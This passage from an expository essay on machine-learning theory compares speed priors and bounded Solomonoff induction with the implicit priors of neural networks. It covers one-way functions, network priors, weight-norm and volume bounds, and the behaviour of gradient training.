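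With this search, the user doesn't have to choose T and t, but the running time still grows exponentially with program length. The Grok 4 budget is enough to complete 81 phases, which would finish 41-bit programs that take a trillion steps, 61-bit programs that take a million and 71-bit programs that take a thousand. The search would finish the 50-bit program above in phase 90, after about 2 × 10^29 steps, which is more than 400 times that budget.

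A speed prior applies the same trade-off to the weights. Filan and colleagues propose one that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the minimal programs p for x.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the original speed prior in 2002, defining it through the phases of Levin's search. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it equals

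S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the same programs,

so it charges twice for length. The difference can change which program has more weight. Compare a 20-bit program that takes 2^40 steps with a 35-bit program that takes 2^10 steps.

| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the longer, faster program |
|---|---|---|
| M (Solomonoff) | 2^(−20) | 2^(−35) |
| S_Kt (Filan and colleagues) | 2^(−60) | 2^(−45) |
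| S_Fast (Schmidhuber) | 2^(−80) | 2^(−80) |

Solomonoff's prior favors the short program by a factor of 2^15, S_Kt favors the faster program by the same factor, and S_Fast gives them equal weight.

The dominance argument still gives an error bound, which now includes a term for running time. If program p prints the sequence, the total log loss of S_Kt on the first n bits is at most |p| + log2 t, where t is the time p takes to print them. For a 200-bit program that needs n² steps, the bound is about 240 bits after a million observations and 260 after a billion. Unlike the bound for M, it keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

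For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a bound of roughly √(n log n) on the extra loss of S_Kt, provided that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities. Their method gives no useful bound for S_Fast. A program for a random source reads coin tosses as part of its input, and S_Fast counts those bits twice, as it does the rest of the program, so the bound can grow in proportion to the amount of data.

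### What the speed priors cost

Filan and colleagues also prove how long their algorithms take to reach any chosen accuracy when calculating each prior. In the table, n is the length of the string. "Exponential" means roughly 2 to the power of n or of a polynomial in n, and "doubly exponential" means 2 to the power of an exponential.

| Prior | Time for any string | Time along a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial for every string? |
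|---|---|---|---|
| S_Kt | Doubly exponential | Exponential | Impossible |
| S_Fast | Exponential | Polynomial | Impossible |

The algorithms run Levin's search until the remaining programs can no longer change the total much. For S_Fast, everything after phase k adds at most 2^(−k). For S_Kt, the remainder can be as large as 2/(k+1), because there are so many long programs and some of them may be fast. To compute a string's prior probability to within 1% when that probability is one in a thousand, 17 phases are enough for S_Fast, or about four million steps. For S_Kt, the method needs 200,000 phases, and the last one alone takes more than 2^200,000 steps.

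The polynomial entry for S_Fast describes only how the time grows as the sequence gets longer. The time also includes a constant factor of at least 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of the program p that prints the sequence. For a 200-bit program, this factor is at least 2^400, far more than the number of 200-bit programs.

Putnam's construction also gives a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior on every string. If such an algorithm existed, the sequence built against it would also take only polynomial time to produce. The error bound would then limit the algorithm to about log n errors on the first n bits, but by construction it gets every bit wrong. The proof doesn't show that exponential time is necessary, and Filan and colleagues leave that question open.

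### Prediction and one-way functions

We can infer little from Putnam's sequences about the data real learners are likely to face. Each sequence takes longer to produce than the predictor it is built to defeat takes to run, and another predictor may predict it easily. Cryptography suggests a more serious obstacle, which is that some data can be produced quickly but no feasible learner can predict them.

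The obstacle depends on one-way functions. A one-way function f is quick to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no feasible algorithm has a realistic chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

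Impagliazzo and Levin connected these functions to Solomonoff's theory. Let F be a function that takes a string of random bits, runs it as a program for T steps, and returns the first n bits of output. F is easy to calculate, and inverting it on data x means finding a program that prints x. Suppose a fast inverter could return such programs at random, in proportion to their weights. We could then run one further and read the next bit, which would be 1 with exactly the probability the time-limited mixture gives it. This would take a single inversion instead of an enormous number of program runs.

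An ordinary inverter might always return the same unrepresentative program. But Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if there are no one-way functions, random inversion is also feasible for every easily computed function.

Impagliazzo and Levin sketch a related method that estimates the probability of a string x directly. If one random program in a million prints x, a random sample of a million programs will probably include one that does, while a much smaller sample probably won't. The size of the smallest sample that includes such a program therefore gives the probability of x to within a small factor. With a fast inverter, a computer can search a huge sample without running every program in it.

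To state their result, let M_T(y) be the probability that a universal machine's output begins with y when the machine runs for T steps on fair coin tosses. The following two statements are equivalent:

- One-way functions do not exist.
- There is a feasible algorithm that takes a string y, a time limit T and an error level ε, and calculates M_T(y) to within a factor of 1 + ε. It succeeds with probability 1 − O(ε) when y comes from any unknown distribution that some algorithm can sample in time T.

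O(ε) means at most a constant times ε. The equivalence holds for different standards of feasibility, so the average time prediction takes is polynomially related to the average time it takes to invert the hardest one-way function. If inverting that function takes exponential time, no method will make universal prediction fast.

Impagliazzo and Levin did not include a proof. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Hirahara and Nanashima present what they describe as the first written one. Their version concerns infinitely-often one-way functions, which only need to be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths. If none exist, a single randomized polynomial-time algorithm works for every distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample. For all sufficiently long strings and every sufficiently large polynomial time limit, its estimate is within a factor of 1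 ± δ of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ.

They then use dominance to turn this estimate into a predictor. If the source has a program of d bits, the mixture's expected extra loss per observation, averaged over m observations, is at most a constant times d/m. About d/(δε²) observations are enough to keep the predicted distribution within ε of the true one at a fraction 1 − δ of positions. Ignoring the constant, 200,000 observations would be enough to predict a source with a 200-bit program to within 0.1 at 90% of positions.

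### What "on average" means

The guarantee holds only on average, so the algorithm may fail on some strings. It covers most strings that an efficient random process produces, including processes that first choose a secret at random and then generate data from it. It does not ensure quick success for every secret.

Hirahara and Nanashima use computational depth to identify the difficult cases. A string's computational depth is the difference between its description length under a time limit and its description length with unlimited time. For example, suppose a string's shortest program has 50 bits but takes a trillion steps, and its shortest program that finishes within a million steps has 500 bits. Under the million-step limit, the string's depth is about 450 bits. The learner's running time grows exponentially with the depth of the secret, so data with a secret like this would take far too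 long to learn. However, efficient random processes rarely produce deep strings. Once the depth is large enough, the upper bound on the probability of exceeding it halves with each additional bit.

The same equivalence extends to many kinds of learning. One is agnostic learning, where the goal is to find a rule nearly as accurate as the best in some class, even if no rule in the class fits perfectly. A much easier goal is to predict labels slightly better than chance on random inputs, when the learner can also ask for the label of any input it chooses. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, for rules computable by polynomial-size circuits, both goals are feasible on average exactly when infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist. If these functions exist, even the easier goal is infeasible in general.

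Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) go further under a different assumption, that an efficient algorithm can approximate the time-limited description length of every string. One efficient predictor would then work for every source with a program of s bits and running time t, including sources with deep secrets. It would run in time polynomial in t and predict accurately at almost every position once the number of observations was large enough compared with s. The assumption would hold if P = NP, or if all NP problems were merely easy on average. It is not known to follow from the absence of one-way functions.

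Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* establishes another link between one-way functions and how closely an algorithm can approximate the minimum description length of programs in agnostic learning. All these results confirm the connection between prediction and cryptography, but none shows whether one-way functions exist.

### A generator with a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Suppose one generator's code takes 2,000 bits on our universal machine. Someone chooses a 128-bit seed by tossing coins, keeps it secret, and reveals the generator's output one bit at a time.

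A program consisting of the code and the seed is 2,128 bits long and prints the whole sequence quickly. If this program fits within the bounded predictor's limits, the predictor's total log loss is at most 2,128 bits, even on a million bits of output. A predictor that gives each bit a probability of 1/2 would have a log loss of a million bits on the same output.

We can also estimate when the predictor learns the pattern. At first, it gives more weight to a short program that treats every bit as a coin toss. If this program takes 20 bits, its weight before rescaling starts at 2^(−20) and halves with every observation. The correct program's weight starts at 2^(−2128) and stays there. If no other program does much better, the two have equal weight after 2,108 observations. Ten observations later, the correct program has about a thousand times as much weight, and the predictor assigns nearly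 all its probability to the correct value of each new bit. If the machine's language already included the generator as a short command, the predictor would reach this point after little more than 128 observations.

Suppose a feasible learner could correctly predict 51% of the generator's bits. On 100,000 real coin tosses, any learner would get about 50,000 right, and a score of 51,000 would be more than six standard deviations above that. The learner's score would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, but no feasible test can do that if the generator is secure. So no feasible learner can do noticeably better than chance, however much output it has already seen.

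Knowing the generator's code would not solve the problem, because the seed would still be secret. There are 2^128 possible seeds, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if testing each one took a single operation, trying them all would take nearly 700 billion times the computation used for Grok 4. A particular generator may be open to a faster attack, but then it is not secure.

This claim is about randomly chosen seeds. A programmer could build one seed into a learner, which would then predict that seed's sequence perfectly but still fail on almost all the others. Putnam's construction needs a new sequence for each predictor, whereas every feasible learner fails to predict this one generator's output for nearly every seed.

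The same problem arises when a learner has to label inputs. A pseudorandom function uses a secret seed to assign labels that look random to any observer with feasible computing power. Impagliazzo and Levin explain that such an observer can ask for the labels of any inputs and still learn nothing useful about the remaining ones. A larger or better chosen training set would not help such an observer, although the bounded predictor could learn the function from roughly as many labels as there are bits in the function's code and seed.

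### What follows for neural networks

Training a network in practice is a feasible computation, and so is running it afterward. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, every such training method must therefore fail on some data that the bounded ideal predicts almost perfectly. This holds for any network design and any feasible amount of data. Gradient training may have further limits, since it struggles with some tasks that other feasible algorithms can solve.

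Replacing programs with networks doesn't make the ideal feasible, because the right parameters are too hard to find. A network of moderate size could reproduce the generator's output if its parameters encoded the generator's code and seed, but no feasible training method can find those parameters from the output alone. The same applies to exact Bayesian learning over a network's parameters. By Bushnaq's bound, such learning has a small total error whenever some suitable network predicts the data well, so anyone who could carry it out efficiently for networks large enough to run the generator could break the generator.

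Trained networks and the ideal predictor may still make similar predictions on natural data. Training text from the internet includes some encrypted messages, and an ideal predictor with generous limits might learn to predict parts of them that look random to a network. But encrypted messages are a small part of most training sets. Conversations and photographs don't come from a process designed to hide a seed, and both people and networks predict them much better than chance.

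For some sources, a feasible predictor can be proved to do well without any unproven assumption. In their 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a family of polynomial-time predictors and show that if any polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of a source to any fixed accuracy at almost every position, then some member of the family can too. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's construction, because competitors whose running time grows faster may require a slower member of the family.

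These predictors divide the past into short blocks and put the completed blocks on a tape that programs can read. To predict the next bit, the computer runs random programs for a limited time, keeps those whose output matches the current block so far, and uses one of them to continue the block. Because the block is short, enough random programs match it by luck. When the current block has ten bits, for example, at least about one in a thousand programs match, up to a constant factor. The method resembles the restarted learner that Ebtekar and colleagues describe.

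Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that a large constant factor may make their predictor too slow for practical use. But they prove that efficient prediction to any fixed accuracy is possible exactly when a time-limited decoder can decode, block by block, codes close to the theoretical minimum length. They relate this to Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier's 2018 observation that deep learning models compress their training data very well in a similar sense, even after accounting for the models' many parameters.

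This is a reason to expect feasible learners to partly agree with the ideal. If a source is efficiently predictable and has a short program within the ideal's limits, then with enough data the best feasible predictors and the ideal both come close to the true probabilities at most positions, and therefore to each other. But Hirahara and Nanashima leave open how large language models relate to their predictor, and their theorem does not show that gradient training finds such a predictor.

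If one-way functions exist, trained networks cannot approximate bounded Solomonoff induction on all data that short, fast programs can generate, so anyone who claims that they approximate it has to specify the kind of data. Even on data where the claim holds, a network may stop matching bounded Solomonoff induction at the first input where the intended rule and a rival rule give different answers.

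## Do a network's parameters weigh functions as programs do?

When an intended rule and a rival rule both fit all the training data, a Bayesian learner's choice between them depends on their starting weights. In the bounded scheme, a rule's starting weight is the share of T-bit programs that compute it. A network has adjustable parameters instead of programs, so the corresponding share is a probability. If someone sets the parameters at random and does no training at all, how likely is the network to compute a particular function? These probabilities make up the network prior:

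P(f) = the probability that N_θ = f,

where θ is a random setting of the parameters and N_θ is the function that the network computes with that setting. The random settings usually come from the same distribution that supplies the starting values for training.

Even a single unit can have a lopsided prior. Suppose a unit has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two parameters, w and b, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. The output for x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output for x = 1 depends on the sign of w + b. These two conditions divide the plane of (w, b) values into four wedges with angles of 135, 45, 135 and 45 degrees. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the probability of each wedge is proportional to its angle. The two constant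 functions occupy the wide wedges, so each has probability 3/8, while copying and reversing have 1/8 each. This preference for constant functions arises without anyone adding it, because b affects both outputs and tends to push them the same way.

In larger networks, many parameter settings compute the same function. As we saw earlier, swapping two units leaves the function unchanged. If units replace negative values with zero, so does doubling the numbers on a unit's inputs and halving those on its outputs. And if later layers multiply a unit's output by zero, the numbers on its inputs can be anything. Those free numbers resemble the unread bits at the end of a short program, which gave short programs their extra weight. A function that needs only a few units leaves many parameters free, so we might expect simple functions to fill more of the parameter space. But this expectation rests only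 on an analogy and has to be checked by measurement.

### Random networks on seven bits

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how a network's parameters weigh functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so listing its outputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits. There are therefore 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

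Description length is incomputable, so they used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated pieces. Repetitive strings have low complexity on this measure, but it misses other kinds of pattern. For example, the output of a pseudorandom generator with a short seed has a short description but would score as complex. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results.

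Earlier work on networks with the common zero-or-positive units had found a relation of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the measured complexity, a and b are constants, and ≲ means "at most, roughly". So complex functions are rare. But the relation sets only an upper limit, and it allows some simple functions to be rare too. The error bound for programs needs a lower limit, because its proof relies on every rule with a short program having at least a certain weight.

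To test whether this bias explains successful learning, Mingard and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest of the network the same. They used a network of 10 layers with 40 units each, in which every unit applies tanh, a smooth function that squeezes its result into the range from −1 to 1. In such a network, the spread of the random parameters, measured by their standard deviation, controls the bias. A small spread puts the network in an ordered regime, in which similar inputs produce similar signals from layer to layer, while a large spread makes it chaotic, so that small differences between inputs grow as they pass through the layers. They mainly compared spreads of 1 and 8, using 100 million random parameter settings for each.

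The chaotic network still favored simple functions. By their estimate, its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But most random settings of its parameters computed complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a weight of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. This nearly happened with a spread of 1.

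If the bias were slightly weaker, so that each function's weight fell as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 would together have 2^16 (about 65,000) times as much weight as those of complexity 20.

Next, Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly does no better than chance on the test half. For simple target functions, the network with a spread of 1 made far fewer test errors than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets, as we should expect, since a bias toward simple functions helps only when the target is simple.

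In another test, the networks had 100 training inputs. In 10,000 samples, every solution from the network with a spread of 1 had a complexity of at most about 70, while every solution from the chaotic network was at least that complex.

A short calculation predicted most of this. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by the level's total prior weight. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found, for both spreads and several targets. This doesn't establish whether gradient training in general samples from the network prior.

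They also tested networks on small sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Increasing the spread or the number of layers led to more test errors, as it had for simple seven-bit functions. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the gap between more and less biased networks. These systems were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is only that the pattern looks the same.

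This is good evidence that a bias toward simple functions can exist before any training and matters for learning. It is weaker evidence about how networks generalize to unfamiliar inputs, because the test inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

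### Which kind of simplicity

Mingard and colleagues suggest that their finding may have fruitful links to Solomonoff induction and its optimality theorems. Sterkenburg is skeptical, though he acknowledges that they word this hope cautiously. He accepts that the match between the network prior, a popular compression algorithm and real data is interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating the network prior as a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior, which he thinks is not very useful and perhaps not even meaningful. He sees identifying a network's bias as only a starting point for finding out which data it suits.

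The small size of the experiment supports him. The strings are only 128 bits long, and a translator between two universal machines can easily be longer than that, so no measurement on them could distinguish Solomonoff's prior from many others that favor repetitive strings.

Solomonoff's guarantees don't carry over either, because Mingard and colleagues don't give a minimum weight for each function. Their result is still useful as a fact about one family of networks. It shows which functions those networks favor and how strong the preference must be to outweigh the growing number of complex alternatives.

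### Volume instead of length

Bushnaq, working at the AI company Goodfire, derived an error bound for networks that doesn't require choosing a measure of simplicity in advance. It applies to a learner that does exact Bayesian updating over a network's parameters. The learner starts with equal weight on every parameter setting within some finite region, and each setting gives every input a probability that its label is 1.

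For programs, the proof kept only the programs that compute a rule r and dropped the rest. With networks, exact agreement is too strict, because parameters are real numbers and specifying one exactly could take infinitely many bits. So Bushnaq chooses a setting w and a tolerance ε, and keeps all the settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w on every possible input. Let V be the volume of the whole region and V_ε the volume of the settings kept. If we measure ε in bits, then after N labels

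total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of w + Nε + log2(V / V_ε).

The last term replaces description length. It is the number of bits needed to locate w in parameter space precisely enough to reproduce its predictions.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each between −1 and 1. A function depends on only 30 of them, and its predictions change by at most 0.01 bits if those 30 stay within 0.01 of their values. Specifying each of the 30 to within a hundredth of its range takes 6.64 bits, and the other 970 need no bits, so the total is about 199 bits. If the function depended on all 1,000 parameters to the same precision, it would require 6,644 bits.

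The best tolerance depends on the amount of data. With a million labels, a tolerance of 0.01 bits per label adds 10,000 bits to the bound. Making the tolerance ten times smaller reduces this to 1,000 bits and, if the permitted ranges shrink in proportion, adds only about 100 bits to the number needed to locate the setting. With 10,000 labels, the same change saves 90 bits and adds about 100, so the larger tolerance is better.

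Like the bound for programs, this one holds wherever the inputs come from, but only for a learner that keeps updating. If the parameter settings that produce a rival rule fill more volume than those that produce the intended rule, the rival starts with more weight, as a rule with a shorter program does.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory describes how such volumes shrink as the tolerance tightens, but it measures agreement differently. It averages the loss over the distribution that the training data come from. Consider the share of prior weight on settings whose average loss is within t of the lowest possible. For small t this share behaves roughly like t^λ, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. More exactly,

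λ = the limit of log(share) / log t as t approaches zero.

Troiani and Murfet define λ through the poles of an integral and cite a proof that this limit gives the same number.

Two small models illustrate this. Each has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior. In the first model, the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², so only w₁ = w₂ = 0 minimizes the loss. In the second, it is (w₁w₂)², so any setting with at least one parameter at zero minimizes the loss.

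| Excess loss | Share of settings within 0.0001 of the best | Bits to locate them | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 13.6 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 5.6% | 4.2 | 1/2 |

The model with (w₁w₂)² has a lower coefficient because its good settings form a cross instead of a point. Its share also includes a logarithmic factor. Another number in the theory, the multiplicity m, describes this factor.

The learning coefficient, λ, determines how much extra loss a Bayesian learner incurs because it doesn't know the best parameters. Sumio Watanabe proved that the learner's total loss on n independent samples exceeds that of the best parameters by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded in probability, where m is the multiplicity of λ. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about λ bits to the extra loss. In an ordinary statistical model, where a single setting is best and the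 loss rises in every direction away from it, λ is half the number of parameters. Networks usually have many equally good settings, so researchers treat λ as an effective parameter count and a measure of how simple the model is.

A low learning coefficient doesn't ensure that nearby parameter settings agree on unfamiliar inputs. Singular learning theory groups settings by their average loss on the training distribution, while Bushnaq groups them only if they agree on everything the learner might encounter. His volume should therefore be no larger than the one in singular learning theory, and his complexity penalty no lower. He does not know how big the difference is for real networks, and asks whether researchers could estimate his volume with the sampling method they already use for the learning coefficient.

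### Translating between networks and programs

Changing the universal machine adds the length of a translator program to the error bound. Bushnaq asks whether switching between programs and networks adds as little, and he states a conjecture for each direction.

The conjecture for going from networks to programs is that the bounded mixture of programs predicts at least as well as the network bound guarantees, apart from an extra term for the length of the description that gives the machine the network's design. This assumes the machine has enough time and memory to run the network. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a universal machine can simulate any network to whatever numerical precision we want.

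Troiani and Murfet proved a result of this kind for the unbounded scheme. They build a fixed machine that imitates Bayesian learning with a given model. The machine uses random bits to choose a small region of the parameter space, prints a sample from the model at the center of that region, then narrows the region before printing the next. The region narrows fast enough that the probability of an output of any length stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian value. Solomonoff's mixture includes this machine, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most a constant that depends on the length of the machine's description. For independent samples, λ log n therefore also appears in an upper bound on the mixture's loss. The proof covers models that a program can calculate and that never give any outcome a probability close to zero.

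The conjecture from programs to networks is that a Bayesian learner with a network predicts as well as any program within the limits, apart from a penalty for the program's length and a fixed penalty for building the machine inside the network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for many network designs. His proof treats a network as any family of functions with adjustable parameters, which includes polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

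Bushnaq first thought that the conjecture would hold for any network design able to imitate a bounded universal machine. The proof was harder than he expected because of the parameters that a given program doesn't need. A program's unread bits can't affect the result, but a network uses all of its parameters in every calculation, so its design has to keep the unneeded ones from disrupting the calculation, whatever their values. His attempts kept giving a bound with a multiple of the program's length instead of the length itself.

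That multiple would matter much more than a translator of fixed length, because the extra bits would grow with the length of the program, without limit. If the multiple were 3, a 200-bit program could take 600 bits and a 1,000-bit program 3,000. A rival rule's lead of 30 bits could grow to 90. He leaves open whether a better construction would remove the multiple or whether the network needs some further property.

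### Fixed depth, loops and written steps

Many networks can't imitate a universal machine. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, updates its representation of a text once in each layer. With 100 layers, it makes 100 updates whether the input is easy or hard, while a program can repeat a loop as often as the input requires. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that networks with a fixed limit on depth or memory are for this reason not universal.

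We could give the network enough layers to imitate every step of a bounded machine, which takes at most t steps. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) constructs such a transformer, with a number of layers proportional to t. But if each layer has its own parameters, every layer has to repeat the same instructions. A rule with a short program and a long running time then needs many correct parameters, so random settings will hardly ever produce it.

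A looped transformer removes the repetition by applying one block of layers again and again, so it reuses its parameters as a program reuses the lines inside a loop. Writing intermediate steps has a similar effect, because the model reads its own text back as input and continues from there. Musat cites proofs that either change makes a transformer universal, provided its working space can keep growing. Real systems limit the number of steps and the length of the text, so they correspond to bounded machines at best.

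### The smallest weights that compute a function

Musat proves that description length is closely linked to the size of a looped transformer's parameters, or weights. Training methods often include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly after each update, so it matters which functions a network can compute with small weights.

In his model, every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed number δ and can't exceed a fixed maximum. The weight norm, raised to the power p, is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay reduces. For functions that some program computes on every input,

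smallest (‖θ‖_p)^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the minimum is over all looped transformers of this kind that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. A weight of size δ adds 1 to the left-hand side, and a larger weight adds more, so the cheapest networks have few non-zero weights. If K(f) is a million bits, the formula gives a norm of about 50,000, or 50,000 weights of size δ.

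The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. Specifying the position of one non-zero weight in a row of a million takes about 20 bits. One half of the proof turns a network into a program by deleting the unused units and listing the position and value of each remaining non-zero weight. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in one large table of weights. A small circuit reads the table entry by entry and passes the result to a fixed part of the network that simulates a universal machine.

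Musat concludes that, with a penalty on the norm of the right size, the best possible solution to the training problem compresses the data about as well as the best hypothesis under a prior of 2^(−K). He is clear that this concerns only global optima, the settings with the lowest penalized loss of all, and that he has not analyzed how training moves through the parameter space. No algorithm could find these optima in general, since a method that always found the smallest norm would also give a good estimate of K for long strings, and K is incomputable. (The work is a preprint, and Musat reports that language-model tools helped to construct the proofs, which he then checked.)

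The theorem is also too coarse to rank rules of similar length. Two quantities whose ratio approaches 1 can still differ by a growing amount, and a fixed gap of 30 bits is small compared with the terms that the formula omits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a 170-bit rule needs a smaller norm than a 200-bit one.

Simplicity may mean something different for networks without loops. Musat describes a 2025 theorem by Arthur Jacot about residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds relating the smallest weight norm of a network that approximates a function to the size of the smallest circuit of logic gates that approximates it. A circuit has no loops, so a calculation that repeats one operation a million times needs about a million copies of it unless there is a shortcut. A circuit's size therefore reflects the amount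 of computation as well as the length of the instructions.

The earlier example compared a 50-bit search through a trillion cases with a 500-bit shortcut. Description length and Levin's measure both favor the search. Circuit size would almost certainly favor the shortcut, because a direct circuit for the search needs at least a trillion gates. If small weights in an ordinary network correspond to small circuits, the network favors rules that take less computation, even when they take longer to describe.

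### Random weights in a looped network

A result about the smallest weights doesn't show what a network with random weights usually computes. Musat briefly examines this question and gets partial, negative results. He draws all the weights independently from one distribution, lets the network grow without limit, and considers the average number of non-zero weights.

If that average grows without limit, the probability of getting a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If the average stays finite, almost none of the networks produce any output, because a few non-zero weights scattered over an enormous network hardly ever form a path from input to output. Under Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, every short working program has a fixed positive probability.

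Skipping random weights and simply defining a prior that falls exponentially with the smallest norm also fails. However steep the exponential is, the total is infinite, so it can't be rescaled to add up to one. This is because the norm grows only as K/log K, so the weight of each function falls more slowly than 2^(−K), while the number of functions grows about as fast as 2^K.

Musat leaves open whether networks with an unlimited number of non-zero weights could still favor short programs, and he has not studied distributions that also choose the network's size at random. But the present evidence makes it hard to equate the two priors. Mingard and colleagues observed a strong bias toward simplicity in networks of fixed depth, which are not universal, but nobody has shown that random weights produce such a bias in the looped networks that are universal.

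### Choosing the prior deliberately

Shaw and colleagues instead choose the prior themselves. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which a model's score is the number of bits needed to describe it plus its log loss on the data, and lower is better. The number of bits needed to describe a network depends on the prior over its parameters. They look for priors under which the lowest score for networks approaches the lowest score for programs, up to a constant, as the limits on time and memory grow.

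A transformer's parameters can provably be given a prior much like that of bounded Solomonoff induction. In the proof's construction, a program z occupies a row of adjustable positions placed before the real input, and the remaining parameters form a fixed interpreter that runs it. The prior gives this setting of the parameters a weight of 2^(−|z|), where |z| is the program's length, and gives no weight to settings outside the construction. The prior resembles that of bounded Solomonoff induction only because somebody designed it that way.

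More conventional choices come close under certain conditions. If the layers share their parameters, the parameters take only a few distinct values, and the number of program positions can vary, a program z takes |z| + log2 R bits plus a constant, where |z| is the program's length in bits and R is the number of memory cells allowed. With a million memory cells, a 200-bit program takes about 220 bits plus the constant. Without these features, the upper bound that Shaw and colleagues can prove grows in proportion to the time and memory allowed, however short the program is. If the program is stored by widening the ordinary layers, the bound grows as the square of the program's length.

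Shaw and colleagues also built a version that ordinary gradient training can use, in which groups of parameters share an adjustable prior made of several bell curves. They tested it by training transformers to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A very short program does this for strings of any length by going through the digits and flipping one bit of memory at every 1. For comparison, they used a compiler instead of training to set the parameters of one network so that it carried out a simple solution.

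| Starting parameters | Training goal | Bits to describe the parameters | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the labels | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest total description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Shortest total description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The description-length goal does favor the hand-built solution, which needs about 3,000 times fewer bits than the one training found. But training from random parameters never came close to that solution, and the network it produced did little better than guessing on longer strings. In a smaller experiment with a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the adjustable prior, which collapsed during training into a single broad cluster of values. The hand-built solution used several narrow clusters.

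## What gradient training does instead

In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, a short solution existed and the training objective favored it, but training from random parameters never reached it. Bounded Solomonoff induction can't fail this way, because every hypothesis is in its collection from the start, so it never has to search for one.

The bounded scheme averages over all its programs and reweights them after each label, so a program with a tiny starting weight can still come to dominate, as the program for the pseudorandom generator did after about 2,100 bits. The order of the examples doesn't affect the final weights, because each update only multiplies them, and a product is the same in any order.

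Gradient training keeps only one parameter setting at a time and replaces it at each step. The gradient, which gives the direction of the step, depends only on the immediate surroundings of the current setting, so a perfect solution farther away doesn't affect the next step. Engineers usually base each step on a small random batch of training examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

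### One run and the average of many

A model with two weights shows how the procedures can give different predictions. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is w₁, which the training example does not determine.

Both inputs in the example are 1, so each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at (0.6, 0), training raises their sum by 0.4 and ends at (0.8, 0.2). If they start at (0, 0.6), it ends at (0.2, 0.8). On the new input, the first trained model outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0.2. A Bayesian learner whose prior for each weight is the same bell curve centered on zero averages over all the weight pairs that fit the example and outputs 0.5.

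Suppose we draw the starting weights from that prior and repeat the training many times. Training determines the sum of the weights but doesn't change their difference. Under this prior, the sum gives no information about the difference, so the final weights of each run are an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior, even though the run never calculates it.

The error bound for the mixture doesn't carry over to a single program, even one drawn at random with exactly the mixture's weights. In the earlier example with programs B and D, the mixture gave a probability of 4/5 to a 0. A learner that drew a single program would draw B four times out of five and predict a 0 with certainty, and would otherwise draw D and predict a 1 with certainty. Whenever it drew the wrong program, its log loss would be infinite.

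### The case for a rough approximation

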